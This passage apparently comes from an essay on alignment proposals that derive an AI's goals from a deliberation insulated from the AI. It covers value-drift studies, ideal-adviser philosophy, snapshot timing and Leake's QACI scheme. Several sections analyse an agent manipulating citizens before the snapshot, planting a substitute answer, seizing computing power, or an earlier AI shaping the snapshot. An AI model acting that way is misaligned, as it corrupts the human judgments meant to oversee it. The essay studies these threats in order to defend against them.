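A country counted as stable if it moved less than 0.13 units per decade, and only four did. At that speed, a country moving in a constant direction would cover 0.39 units in the thirty years of the deliberation, about the distance between the average country and the centre. Thirty years is therefore long enough for a large change. But only ten countries kept a clear direction. Six turned back, among them Japan, India and Zimbabwe, and the other twenty did not clearly do either. Anyone who extended a country's past trend to guess where its deliberators would end up could easily be wrong about the direction as well as the distance.

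Daryani and colleagues then asked four language models to estimate how the population of each country would answer the survey. When the question named no year, the models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions, but their estimates often matched an older wave of the survey better. When the question named the years, the estimates moved in roughly the right direction but not far enough. The table shows the lag and the median share of the real movement that each model reproduced in the ten countries with a clear direction.

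| Language model | Average lag behind the latest survey | Share of real movement reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% |

Some of the lag may be plain inaccuracy, because a model's answers can match the latest wave or an older one but never a later one, so every error counts as a lag. Picking a wave at random would give an average lag of a little over one wave, and the models' lags were between 0.67 and 0.97 waves. The results for countries that reversed direction do not have this problem, and they are worse. Across six countries and four models, the models reproduced the reversal in four of 24 cases, by a test that required both a sharp turn and at least half the real distance. No one had trained them for this task, and later models may do better. But people had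 already written at length about this history, and an agent that has to estimate the values of people in an AI-free world would have no such text to learn from.

Qiu and colleagues worked on a much longer scale, using texts from 1221 to 2022. They further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, on each century's texts. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of nine centuries, and the researchers used their answers to a long questionnaire to score them on 19 dimensions of morality and outlook. They then tested whether an AI system that learns from these stand-ins, one century at a time, could keep up with their values or anticipate later ones. Some systems adopted the values of the current century, while others extended the trend from earlier centuries and adopted the result.

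Extending the trend gave no consistent advantage. On the test of anticipating later values, where a perfect score is 45, it helped only with the training method that did worse overall. That method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model. Its best scores were 23.3 for adopting current values and 29.5 for extending the trend. Direct preference optimization, which trains a system directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, scored 31.7 for adopting current values and at best 31.3 for extending the trend. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

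It is also doubtful that the stand-ins hold the values of their centuries. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any of the historical material, and the software that cleaned the old texts also put them into modern English. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tentatively concludes that a reliable simulation of past perspectives may require a model trained on period prose from the start.

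Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built such a model from English texts published between 1700 and 1913. They gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. This improbability began to rise for events shortly before 1913 and stayed higher for later ones, while under a modern model it remained roughly flat. This shows the missing facts directly, but the model is a weak stand-in for people of 1913. Even its better-informed version could give correct information about only 20% of the earlier events, and 6% if it also had to name the right year. Some later knowledge also got in. The dataset dated some journals by the year they began, so it included volumes from after 1913, and the model could recall the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have got in too,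 which is harder to detect.

### One history or two

All of this evidence follows people along one history, whereas the fitness of a verdict depends on the distance between two. Let v(t) stand for people's values in the actual world in year t, and v′(t) for values in the AI-free world. Both start from the same snapshot, v(0). A survey repeated after t years measures |v(t) − v(0)|. The gap that matters to the citizens waiting for the drug is |v(t) − v′(t)|, and the most that the two separate changes can establish about it is an upper limit:

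|v(t) − v′(t)| ≤ |v(t) − v(0)| + |v′(t) − v(0)|.

If people in each world moved 0.39 units on the survey map, the gap between them could be anything from zero to 0.78.

Where it falls in that range depends on why values change. Nearly every country that Daryani and colleagues studied moved towards secular values and self-expression. If the causes of that shift operate with or without the agent, both worlds will share it, and even a large shift will not separate their values. An event that happens in only one world can. Daryani and colleagues point to several former Soviet states, where people turned back towards traditional values and a concern with security after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. The longevity drug would be such an event.

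Past surveys may give a fair idea of how much an AI-free society would change in thirty years. But they include no country where an agent does sixty years of medical research in six, so the other term in the formula is unknown. The intervals studied also poorly match the two years between the drug's appearance and the citizens' revised ranking. The kidney study covers eight days, and *ProgressGym* moves a century at a time. The World Values Survey comes closest, with three or four readings per country over about two decades.

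These studies could detect new answers to the questions on their lists, but not questions that nobody had thought to ask when the lists were drawn up, such as who should get the first doses. The kidney study kept to the same eight features, and the survey comparison to the same ten indicators. Qiu and colleagues deliberately removed every question that required knowledge of a particular period.

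## Whether a hypothetical judge's verdict applies to actual people

Philosophers faced a similar problem before anyone proposed insulated deliberation for AI. Many have held that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want if they knew enough. But this better-informed person is hypothetical, like the deliberators, and may be so different from the actual person that what the better-informed one wants might not be good for the actual one.

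### The fully informed self

Philosophers call this view a full-information account of a person's good. In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel (2001) credits Henry Sidgwick with perhaps the first explicit version. For Sidgwick, your future good is what you would now desire on the whole if you accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of everything you could do. John Rawls, Richard Brandt and many others later developed or endorsed accounts of this kind.

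Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses an example from Bernard Williams that shows the appeal of basing people's reasons on what they would want if they knew the facts. Someone wants to drink from a glass that they believe contains gin, but it contains petrol. They would lose the desire if they knew, so they have no real reason to drink. This corrects their mistake without imposing anyone else's values on them. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes the same advantage by asking why people should take an interest in their own good if it had no connection with what moves them. Williams was writing about reasons for action, and Sidgwick about a person's good, but both kinds of account face the same problem.

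In its simplest form, the account is a definition with a condition inside it:

X is good for A if and only if A would want X if A were fully informed.

A definition that relies on a hypothetical condition can fail because making the condition true may change the thing being defined. Robert Shope called overlooking this the "conditional fallacy" in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978), and found it in several theories of knowledge and in Rawls's definition of "good". Suppose we define what is good for a patient as what she would want if she were fully informed. The patient wants to know her diagnosis, but a fully informed version of her already knows it and so has no desire to find out. The definition therefore implies that finding out would do the actual patient no good, which is plainly wrong.

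The definition can also count too many things as good. Sobel discusses an example in which the fully informed self has a refined palate and prizes an expensive wine. The ordinary self can't tell it from a cheap one, so it is hard to believe the expensive wine is much better for them.

A world without the agent creates the same difficulty. The agent's absence protects the verdict from its influence, but also leaves people there with no reason to want to inspect its records, limit what it may do or keep a switch that turns it off. If the good of the actual citizens were whatever the people in that world wanted for themselves, it would include no oversight of the agent.

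### The ideal self as an adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changes the question to avoid this result. He calls the actual person A and imagines an idealized version, A+. A+ has full information about A's constitution, capacities, circumstances and history, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. A+ presumably wants no more information, since there is none left to get, but may well want to want it if put back in A's ignorant position.

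His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would upset his stomach further, and that clear fluids would help with his illness and his homesickness. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids. Given all this, he would want Lonnie to drink them.

Michael Smith took a similar approach to reasons for action, and his terms are still used. On the example model, people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would do. On the advice model, they have reason to do what those selves would want them to do, given how they actually are. Tubert explains the difference with Smith's version of a case by Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her rational self would walk over and shake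 hands. If the actual player tried that, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent, so an adviser who knew this would tell her to leave the court and calm down.

Johnson (1997) defends the example model in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, arguing that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. One way might be to include the player's temper in her circumstances and ask what a rational person would do about a temper like that. But whoever answers this question has to know about the temper, just as the adviser does. The choice between the two models therefore matters little for AI-free deliberation, since both require the same facts.

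Sobel thinks the advice model is clearly better because of what he calls fragile reasons, which A has but A+ lacks. For example, there might be a taste that everyone is glad to have experienced once but nobody wants to experience again. People who have tried it would recommend it to those who haven't, yet have no reason to try it again themselves. Sobel uses such cases against Williams's view that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. Robertson Ishii, in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, denies that these cases refute Williams. Whichever of them is right about Williams, the citizens' reason to keep a switch for the agent is fragile in Sobel's sense, because the deliberators don't have it.

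Advice can also change the person who receives it. Kate Manne ties a person's reasons to what would move that person after a conversation with an ideal adviser. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, objects with the case of a lonely woman whom even the shortest conversation exhausts for weeks. She has an excellent reason to ring an old friend, but talking to the adviser would leave her too exhausted to want to. Railton's adviser escapes this objection because A+ forms an opinion about A without ever meeting A. Insulated deliberators never meet the citizens either, so the separation of the two worlds helps them avoid the objection too.

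### Whether anyone could give such advice

To compare two ways of living, an adviser such as A+ has to know what each is like, and a description may not be enough. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel questions whether one mind could hold all the relevant experiences together, since some depend on not having had others. A villager who has never heard of city life may be content in a way that nobody can experience after ten years in a city. If A+ tries the lives one after another, each affects how the next one feels. Perhaps A+ could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering several lifetimes would be unlike anything that happens to people, and it is unclear why the resulting preferences should count as A's.

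Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the argument with two choices. Someone who picks licorice ice cream over peach keeps the same tastes either way. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no independent personality on which to base a preference.

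Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine such an adviser but does not show that one is impossible. He adds that her argument applies only to accounts that require full information. An account could instead require that people know all they are capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. This standard seems lower, but it is enough for many questions. Deciding who should get the first doses of a drug, for example, takes a good understanding of illness, ageing and waiting, which ordinary people can acquire.

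Railton had anticipated a related worry about whether there is any definite fact about what A+ would want. He suggests that a large change in belief could consist of many small ones, and people often know how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing. This works only if the order of the changes makes no difference. Railton admits that this is a big "if", and the villager's case is a reason to doubt it. He also observes that as people's beliefs grow more alike, their desires tend to as well. With a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, one could work out A's interests from facts about A, without imagining A+.

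Having several advisers may also help. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on LessWrong, proposes simulating many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths. Some of them then vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. No single mind has to hold every experience. But if each version votes for the life it knows, the result depends on how many versions of each kind the designers simulate. A society of deliberators would have the same advantage over a lone adviser and the same weakness.

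Even if a hypothetical adviser could exist, their advice might have no authority over the person advised. Rosati gives the example of someone who makes friends uncomfortable by freely pointing out their faults. An adviser must be able to empathize with the friends to understand their discomfort, but if the actual person lacks empathy, the advice may not move them. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants them to. He considers it an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted.

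Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motivations, so someone who lacks empathy but would like to be kinder has a motive of their own to listen to the adviser. Rosati's solution, which Sobel describes, adds a second test, under which the adviser's opinion counts only if the actual person, thinking under the best conditions normally attainable, would care about what they would want in the adviser's position. Citizens who feared manipulation might well pass this test at year 0 and endorse a deliberation that the agent cannot influence. After two years of watching the doses go to the young, they might care much less about what people without the drug would decide.

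David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealize at all, in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Against Utilitarianism*, another LessWrong post. People trust someone with good eyesight to read a watch because good eyesight helps in finding out the time, which doesn't depend on who looks. But if a person's good is simply what their ideal self wants, the ideal self has no separate fact to get right, and it becomes unclear why its wishes should matter more than anyone else's.

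Railton answers that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and surroundings, and that the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reflect those facts. On this view, the adviser is a source of evidence, which can mislead. Suppose Lonnie-Plus keeps all his powers of reasoning but believes that Lonnie is healthy and at home. He may then reason faultlessly and still see no harm in the milk, because he is wrong about Lonnie's circumstances.

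### Advice about a drug the advisers lack

In Smith's terms, the deliberators live in the evaluating world and the citizens in the evaluated world. Smith and Railton can stipulate that the ideal person knows the evaluated world, but the AI-free proposal includes no way for the deliberators to learn about the citizens' circumstances.

On the example model, the agent should do what the deliberators would do. In year 6 the deliberators have no longevity drug and no queue for it. They may be spending their health budget on hospital beds for people over 65, whose numbers they expect to grow. An agent that copied them would build wards for patients whom the drug might keep well, and would have no example to follow in distributing the doses.

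A ranking by healthy years gained is harder to classify. It has the form of advice, because we can use it to grade whatever happens in the actual world, including who gets a dose. But its makers were deciding how to run their own hospitals, so applying their ranking to the drug amounts to following their example.

Now suppose the deliberators do consider the citizens' problem and agree on a principle: nobody should lose the whole benefit of the drug so that someone else can avoid losing part of it. As before, people stay healthy until 65 and the drug doubles the healthy years that remain. Let a be a person's age and T the number of years until there are enough doses for everyone. Someone under 65 gains 65 − a healthy years from a dose now. After waiting, they gain 65 − a − T, or nothing if that figure is negative. They therefore lose everything by waiting if

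a ≥ 65 − T.

If T is 1, only people aged 64 should go first. If T is 10, the group runs from 55 to 64, and if T is 30, it starts at 35. The principle is the same each time, but the advice depends on how quickly the citizens' factories can expand vaccine production. Deliberators who assumed a two-year wait, because expansion takes that long in their own country, would give priority to people aged 63 and 64. If the shortage lasted ten years, a 60-year-old would then wait with everyone else and get nothing. The deliberators could give a conditional verdict, leaving T for the agent to fill in. Or they could receive news of the actual shortage, but that would give the agent a reason to influence what they hear.

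The deliberators would also need to know about the people in the queue. After thirty years of patient discussion, they might favour a lottery within the priority group, because they trust one another to accept the result. But if the actual citizens trust their health ministry so little that the losers would bribe its staff, a public list ordered by date of birth may work better. As in the squash player's case, the best arrangement for calm people may be a bad one for the people who have to live with it.

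Under Tubert's rule, an adviser should take certain facts about a person's mind as given, including what the person is capable of and any desires that don't rest on other desires. The adviser should discard a desire that rests on another one through a false belief or bad reasoning, such as the wish to drink from the glass of petrol. Suppose the citizens support the ranking by healthy years only because they want to treat everyone fairly and believe the ranking does that. If the shortage proves that belief wrong, advisers should set the ranking aside. A 60-year-old's wish to stay healthy usually rests on no such belief, so advisers should take it as given.

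The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing in detail what the citizens want and why. The deliberators can't safely substitute their own desires. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires of A+'s own situation when considering A's. He compares this to how a survey can alter the opinions it measures, and treats it as a reason for caution rather than scepticism. The deliberators have a harder task than A+, since they would have to set aside thirty years of their own lives and imagine the citizens' lives without full information about them.

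How the deliberators phrase their advice also matters. Railton's adviser says what A should want, but Sobel notes that wanting one thing can be merely a means to another. A lonely man might make friends most easily by taking up tennis and wanting to win. His ideal self would then want him to want to win, although the friendships are what would be good for him. Sobel suggests asking instead what kind of life the ideal self wants the ordinary one to have. If the deliberators concluded that 60-year-olds would be happier if they stopped wanting the drug, a powerful agent that took this as its goal would try to change their minds, and it could do so even if the verdict itself remained perfectly insulated.

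With full information about the shortage, the deliberators could give relevant advice, but their authority over the citizens would still weaken with time. Railton's account is persuasive partly because A+ is a version of A, and so has what he calls "the deepest sort of identification" with A's fate. In year 6, every adult in the queue was alive at the snapshot and has a counterpart in the AI-free world, or had one who has since died. After the snapshot, though, small differences in timing lead to different children being conceived, so by year 30 hardly anyone under 29 in the actual country has a counterpart among the deliberators. To these younger citizens, the deliberators are well-meaning strangers from a country much like their own. Advice from strangers can be excellent, but these citizens can't accept it on the ground that it is what they themselves would have wanted.

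## Taking the starting snapshot early or late

The date of the snapshot determines who deliberates, because the deliberators are the people alive on that date and, later, their descendants. It also determines what they know at the start and which influences have already reached them. An early snapshot contains none of the agent's effects, but the people in it know less about the world in which the agent will act.

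Let s(t) be the snapshot at date t, and let the agent's launch be at year 0. The verdict is then

V = D(s(t), h′).

If t is 0 or earlier, the agent cannot change s(t). If t is later, s(t) is part of the actual history h, so the agent can affect the verdict through it, however well the designers isolate the counterfactual world from t onwards.

Suppose the designers take the snapshot in year 8 of the drug example. The deliberators then know about the drug, have watched the agent hand out the doses, and have probably revised their ranking, so most of the gaps in their knowledge are gone. But the agent has had eight years to influence them. As before, an early dose scores 45 under the old ranking and 40 under the new one. If the citizens have a 0.9 chance of revising, a dose is worth 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 40 = 40.5 on average. If the agent can cut that chance to 0.1, a dose is worth 44.5. The agent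 therefore gains 4 points a dose by influencing the citizens before the snapshot, and nothing by influencing them afterwards. An agent that knows the date would concentrate its efforts just before it. The deliberators might see through this later, but the designers would be relying on them to do so.

### Identifying a person by a random file

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is the clearest design with an early snapshot. Leake's index, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, lists it as a way to implement a long reflection, in which people think about their values for a very long time before doing anything irreversible. The snapshot is a single morning, and the only deliberator is a person Leake calls Cindy.

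A program on Cindy's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, partly from her webcam. Leake calls this file the question. In one version, Cindy spends a day with it and then sends back a file of her own, the answer. The agent's program starts to optimize only after the answer arrives. Its goal is to maximize the utility function that Cindy's answer that day would have defined if the question file had instead contained the words "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill the gigabyte.

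The two files only serve to identify Cindy on a particular day, so what she actually wrote doesn't matter. A one-gigabyte file contains eight billion bits, so the chance that another random file of that size matches it is one in 2^8,000,000,000. An agent that finds the file in its model of the past has therefore found Cindy, and can consider what she would have done with a different file.

One day is too short to work out what an AI should value, so Cindy may pass the problem on. Her answer is a mathematical expression that can refer to the result of another hypothetical day, on which the question file contains her notes. The Cindy of that day reads the notes, adds to them and passes them on again. This continues until one Cindy writes a utility function that refers to no further days. As in Christiano's proposal, nobody has to run any of these days.

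In a formal version, Leake and Persson define what it means to replace the file. Let w be the complete state of a world that contains the random file q. They consider pairs of programs, f and g. The program f splits the world into the file and everything else, which they call τ, and g puts the two back together:

f(w) = (q, τ) and g(q, τ) = w.

The counterfactual world is g(q′, τ), where q′ is the new text. A second search goes through that world's futures to find Cindy's answer, which carries a signature that depends on both the answer and q′. Many pairs of programs satisfy the equations, and some of them might change Cindy along with the file. Leake and Persson give more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to run, and to pairs whose counterfactual world shares more of its past with the actual one. In this version, Cindy's answer scores the agent's possible actions, and it can take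 a hypothesis about the world as an input.

The interval is safe from the agent because it comes before the launch. Cindy's day is over by the time the agent starts to optimize, so the agent can learn more about what she was like that morning but can't change that. The hypothetical days are also safe, because the agent's program is still waiting for an answer on each of them.

The agent could still try to plant a substitute by copying the random file onto another computer after the launch and having someone more obliging answer it. Leake and Persson guard against this by starting the search from data recorded before the question file existed and preferring the match closest in time.

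A million rounds would give Cindy about 2,700 years of thinking, but she would never be more than a day older than she was on the morning of the snapshot. This keeps her from drifting away from her contemporaries, as a society that deliberates for thirty years would, but it also keeps her from gaining experience. If her day fell just before the launch in the drug example, she might think of the question of who should get the first doses in one round and refine the answer in later ones. But she would never have lived with the drug, and in any round she could spend at most an afternoon imagining it.

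### Objections to QACI

When Leake explained the proposal, readers objected that Cindy loses her memory after every round and can keep only what fits in the file. One reader replied that a gigabyte holds a billion letters. That is about 170 million words, so the file is large enough, but Cindy can absorb only a small part of her predecessors' work in a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute for ten hours gets through 150,000 words, less than a thousandth of the file. Leake suggests that the file could contain software, which Cindy would improve in each round and use in the next. A good search tool would help a great deal, although she would still have to trust conclusions she has no time to check.

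Accidents are another worry. On one of the hypothetical days, Cindy might get hit by a truck, or spill coffee on her keyboard and send back nonsense that the agent interprets as mathematics. Even if the chance of this is only one in a million per day, a chain of a million rounds has a 63% chance of breaking somewhere. Leake's remedy is to put slightly different versions of each question to a thousand Cindys and combine their answers, discarding any that are missing or garbled. This should work well for accidents like these, but less well for mistakes the Cindys share, since they are all the same person on the same morning. A persuasive bad idea could spread through the whole network, and Leake's only answer is that this seems unlikely enough.

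Someone else might also launch a dangerous AI on one of the hypothetical days, and that AI might realize where it was and write its own answer. Leake accepts that this is possible, that a thousand Cindys would probably not prevent it, and that the plan depends on it not happening. Leake has suggested longer intervals and more participants, and one reader thought six months with the whole alignment community would be more likely to succeed than a few hours with one person. But the risk of someone launching a dangerous AI also grows with the length of the interval.

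One reader also objected that counterfactuals may be ill-defined. In the hypothetical world, a program has apparently turned webcam noise into an English sentence, which would never happen. To make that world consistent, one could change only the bytes on the disk, the light that reached the camera, or the program itself, and Cindy might react differently to each. Leake replied that the mathematics would still define a counterfactual, though possibly the wrong one. That is a fair reply, but a mistake in the definition would be built into the goal, and the agent would have no reason to correct it. The reader preferred an agent that stays uncertain about which counterfactuals people would endorse, while Leake thought accuracy would be enough.

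QACI also relies on the agent behaving well while it doesn't yet know its goal. In Leake's story, it takes over much of the world's computing power to improve its estimate, and scans Cindy's brain. Leake hopes it would do this carefully, because it could guess early on that Cindy would hate the damage. Another participant, who came to think the plan mostly workable after long discussions with Leake, worried instead that the agent might be so unsure of its goal that it would do nothing forever. Several readers thought the hard part is building an AI that reliably pursues a goal written as mathematics, which nobody knows how to do.

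### Whether long deliberation ends in the same place

An early date would have little downside if deliberation led to the same verdict wherever it began. People from 1926 and people from 2026 would start with different opinions but eventually agree, so nobody would need to risk a later snapshot to get up-to-date values.

This hope is often associated with coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the motive with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks build a superintelligent AI. If they had programmed in their own values, it might have spent eternity arranging glorious deaths in battle. The problem is to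 find what they could have done instead that would not have ruined the future for everyone after them.

Arbital gives two reasons why it would not have worked for the Greeks to tell the AI to do whatever people would think best a thousand years later. The AI would affect what people came to think, and if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while altering their own brains. The Greeks would have needed a test for which changes of mind count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better.

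An AI-free world removes only one of these problems, the AI's influence. A thousand years of accidents would still shape its verdict, which would include every change of mind that survived them, whether an argument persuaded people or a war wore them down. The deliberators would have to apply the test themselves, and a society that had gone astray might not notice it was failing.

In *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, the forum user cousin_it asked what evidence there is for convergence. According to the post, one justification for CEV was that extrapolating the values of Archimedes and of a modern American should give similar results. This assumes that values have mostly progressed rather than drifted. Modern people think their values are better than those of ancient Syracuse, but they judge by modern values, and people whose values had drifted at random would think the same.

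One commenter answered that people use many of the same mental processes for moral questions as for factual ones, and that these processes must have improved because people have become much better at answering factual questions. This is the best independent evidence in the discussion, but it supports convergence only for the parts of morality that depend on facts and reasoning. Another commenter gave the example of people brought up to worship one god, who may understand that they would have worshipped another if they had been swapped at birth, and still worship just as sincerely.

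Others under cousin_it's post disagreed about how much convergence to want. One thought that Archimedes would very likely reach the modern answer if he could think a billion times faster, live for a thousand years with the rest of humanity and learn everything the AI knows. A critic replied that if the starting person matters so little, it is unclear why the procedure needs one. The obvious response is that it needs something all human minds share, which Archimedes has and a chimpanzee lacks. On that view, the date of the snapshot hardly matters. But the AI-free deliberators lack the advantages that the first commenter gave Archimedes. In particular, they don't know what the agent knows, and converging on the same values would not make up for that.

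Yudkowsky does not assume that everything converges. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could specify one. Fred's different possible futures would probably produce different AIs. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and where it is large, he wants the AI to leave people's options open. He also allows that different reasonable definitions of what people would want could lead to different stable results, and he accepts this as long as each result is a good place to live.

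The agent can't tell from a single AI-free history how much the verdict would vary across others. It could estimate this by considering many histories that start from the same snapshot, and then act boldly only where their verdicts agree. It could also vary the date of the snapshot. If its estimates from snapshots of 1990, 2010 and 2026 all favoured the same rule for allocating scarce drugs, the choice of date would matter little for that rule. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because people from all three dates might share a mistake.

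Even real convergence may be too slow. Suppose deliberation closes 2% of the remaining gap between two societies each year. After 30 years, 55% of the original gap remains, and after 300 years, only 0.2% does. If there are two stable endpoints instead of one, a small difference at the start can decide which one a society reaches, and the gap then widens over time. The surveys described earlier show that values change a good deal over a few decades, but not which of these cases applies.

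Deliberation might also fail to get anywhere. A person thinking alone can easily get stuck or talk themselves into something strange, and groups do too. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating the person someone would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people normally grow up in contact with others. QACI's Cindy is less isolated, since she starts each day as an ordinary member of society, but her closest colleague for 2,700 years is herself. Civilization seems to have made moral progress over the very long run, but nobody understands why well enough to be confident of reproducing it. *Humans Reflecting on HRH*, a post about the theoretical limits of such processes, says that even the best reflection people could achieve is not guaranteed to converge to human values.

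### People born after the snapshot

People born after the snapshot have their own complaint, which is that the agent acts on their behalf under a procedure they had no part in. They have no counterparts in the AI-free world. If people live to about 80 and the population is steady, they make up more than a third of the country by year 30 and about three-quarters by year 60.

One argument against binding later people to the snapshot's values is that concern for others has widened over time, and it would be presumptuous to assume that it stopped widening on the date of the snapshot. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He asks, "But should the past have a veto over the future?" and uses the example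 to question whether an AI's programmers should inspect the outcome before letting it happen.

Besides preserving old opinions, a fixed goal could give the agent a reason to keep people's values from changing. If its plans went more smoothly while people held the values they had at the snapshot, it would have a reason to make certain arguments harder to find, for instance. Insulating the verdict from the agent's influence doesn't prevent this, because the agent would be influencing people to stop them from obstructing its plans, not to change the verdict.

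The usual reply is that a snapshot fixes only where deliberation starts. The Greeks' deliberators might have stopped valuing glorious death after a few centuries of argument. *Morality as Fixed Computation* suggests that the word "right" names a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework, so people can change their answers in response to moral arguments without changing the question. Similarly, Yudkowsky describes his proposal as an "initial dynamic" for asking what solution people want, and the result might be to replace the AI with something quite different or to shut it down. QACI also leaves the outcome open, since Cindy's first answer can be little more than a request for more time.

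This reply deals with the charge that the opinions of one year would bind everyone forever, but it is less convincing as an answer to people who want a say themselves. Arbital defends consulting only the living because that boundary is simple and includes everyone in the current political process. The procedure can still give weight to the dead or to animals if the living would decide on reflection to do so. Arbital also includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who have no political power, partly because "They'll actually be present in the future", a reason that also applies to everyone born after the snapshot. A commenter on the page lists several other ways to divide influence, including one that counts future generations, and doubts that any of them is so natural that nobody could argue for another.

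The deliberators could try to make up for this by deferring to later citizens, for example by deciding that in year 30 the agent should do whatever the citizens of that year think best. Young people's views would then count, but the agent would again have a reason to influence what they say. A later snapshot has the same drawback, because everyone it adds has grown up under the agent's influence.

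### A snapshot taken now

An early snapshot is meant to show people as they were before AI affected them, but it is already too late to take one. Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots every week. That figure doesn't measure how much chatbots have changed anyone's views, but people ask them for advice and use them to work out what they think, and people who never use them still talk to people who do.

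The influence of earlier chatbots on people does not by itself break insulation. If the designers took a snapshot this month and launched the agent next year, the agent could not change what those chatbots had already told people, so its policy would still have no effect on the verdict. The snapshot would include the chatbots' influence alongside that of schools, newspapers and advertising.

The problem would be more serious if an earlier system had a reason to influence the snapshot. A company's current AI might help choose the snapshot's date or advise the people who will deliberate, and it might also share goals with the agent that the company builds next. It could then shape the starting conditions before the launch, which the agent can't do afterwards. QACI's waiting program doesn't protect against this, because it stops only one agent from acting during the interval. If Cindy had spent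 the previous year discussing ethics with a predecessor of that agent, each of her million rounds would begin from what she took away from those conversations.

The designers would also have to decide what happens to existing AI in the counterfactual world. If they leave it in place, people there may build a powerful agent within the thirty years, and the deliberation will no longer be free of AI. If they delete it, hundreds of millions of people lose a tool they use every week, and the deliberators spend their first years coping with a disruption that never happened in the actual world. Freezing the systems at their present level seems the least bad of the three options, although someone would have to enforce the freeze, and the deliberators would know they were living under it.

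A snapshot from before chatbots would avoid some of this. One from 2021 would predate ChatGPT, but recommender systems had already been choosing what people read for years. A much older snapshot would still include people who had been manipulated, since leaders stirred up nationalism for their own ends long before computers. The designers would have to judge whether AI's influence is worse in kind or only newer. One reason it could be worse is that a single system can talk to millions of people at once, so its errors don't cancel out across a population as the errors of millions of separate advisers might.

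QACI can't use an old date. Cindy has to know how the scheme works and receive the random file before the agent starts, so the interval can't be earlier than the day someone sets it up. A design that starts from a whole society could use 2021, but the agent would have to reconstruct that society from records and from the memories of people who have since changed. Those people's memories are least reliable about their own past views, which the agent most needs to know, because people tend to assume they have always thought what they think now.

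## Verdicts written as rules that take the actual world as input

The deliberators can allow for facts they don't have by returning a conditional verdict, which is a function U instead of an answer. Its input w is a complete description of the actual world, including its history and everything the agent does in it. The agent works out U(w) for each world it could bring about. Nobody has to send the deliberators the missing facts, because the agent fills them in when it applies the function.

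The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants a function of the same type. One ingredient of its research plan is a mathematically well-defined function that scores the goodness of a model's outputs, or perhaps of states of the world. The function may be slow and impractical to compute.

The deliberators could try to write U as a list of cases with a score for each. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts matter when allocating a drug, such as whether a patient has children or whether more doses will arrive within a year. These give 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. One person judging a case a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to judge them all. With forty facts, a million people would each need about nine years.

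A general rule is much shorter than a list of verdicts for every combination of facts. If each of twenty facts adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the rule needs only twenty numbers, and letting each pair of facts interact takes another 190. A rule also covers combinations that nobody considered, as long as the deliberators thought to include the individual facts.

For the longevity drug, the rule could be the earlier principle that scarce doses go first to people who would lose the whole benefit by waiting. The agent finds out how long the shortage will last and works out which ages come first.

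As a function, the rule could be

U(w) = H(w) − T(w) · N(w).

H is the total healthy years people live, and T is the length of the shortage in years. N is the number of people who miss the whole benefit while a dose goes to someone who could have waited and still benefited. In a ten-year shortage, a 20-year-old who waits loses ten healthy years, while a 64-year-old who waits loses only one, so H is nine years higher if the 20-year-old goes first. The penalty of ten is just enough to put the 64-year-old first.

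### Changing the world and changing the judge

The agent is meant to raise its score by changing w. For example, if it builds a second factory, the shortage ends sooner and people live more healthy years. Insulation forbids only changes to U, much as footballers may change the score by scoring goals but not by rewriting the rules.

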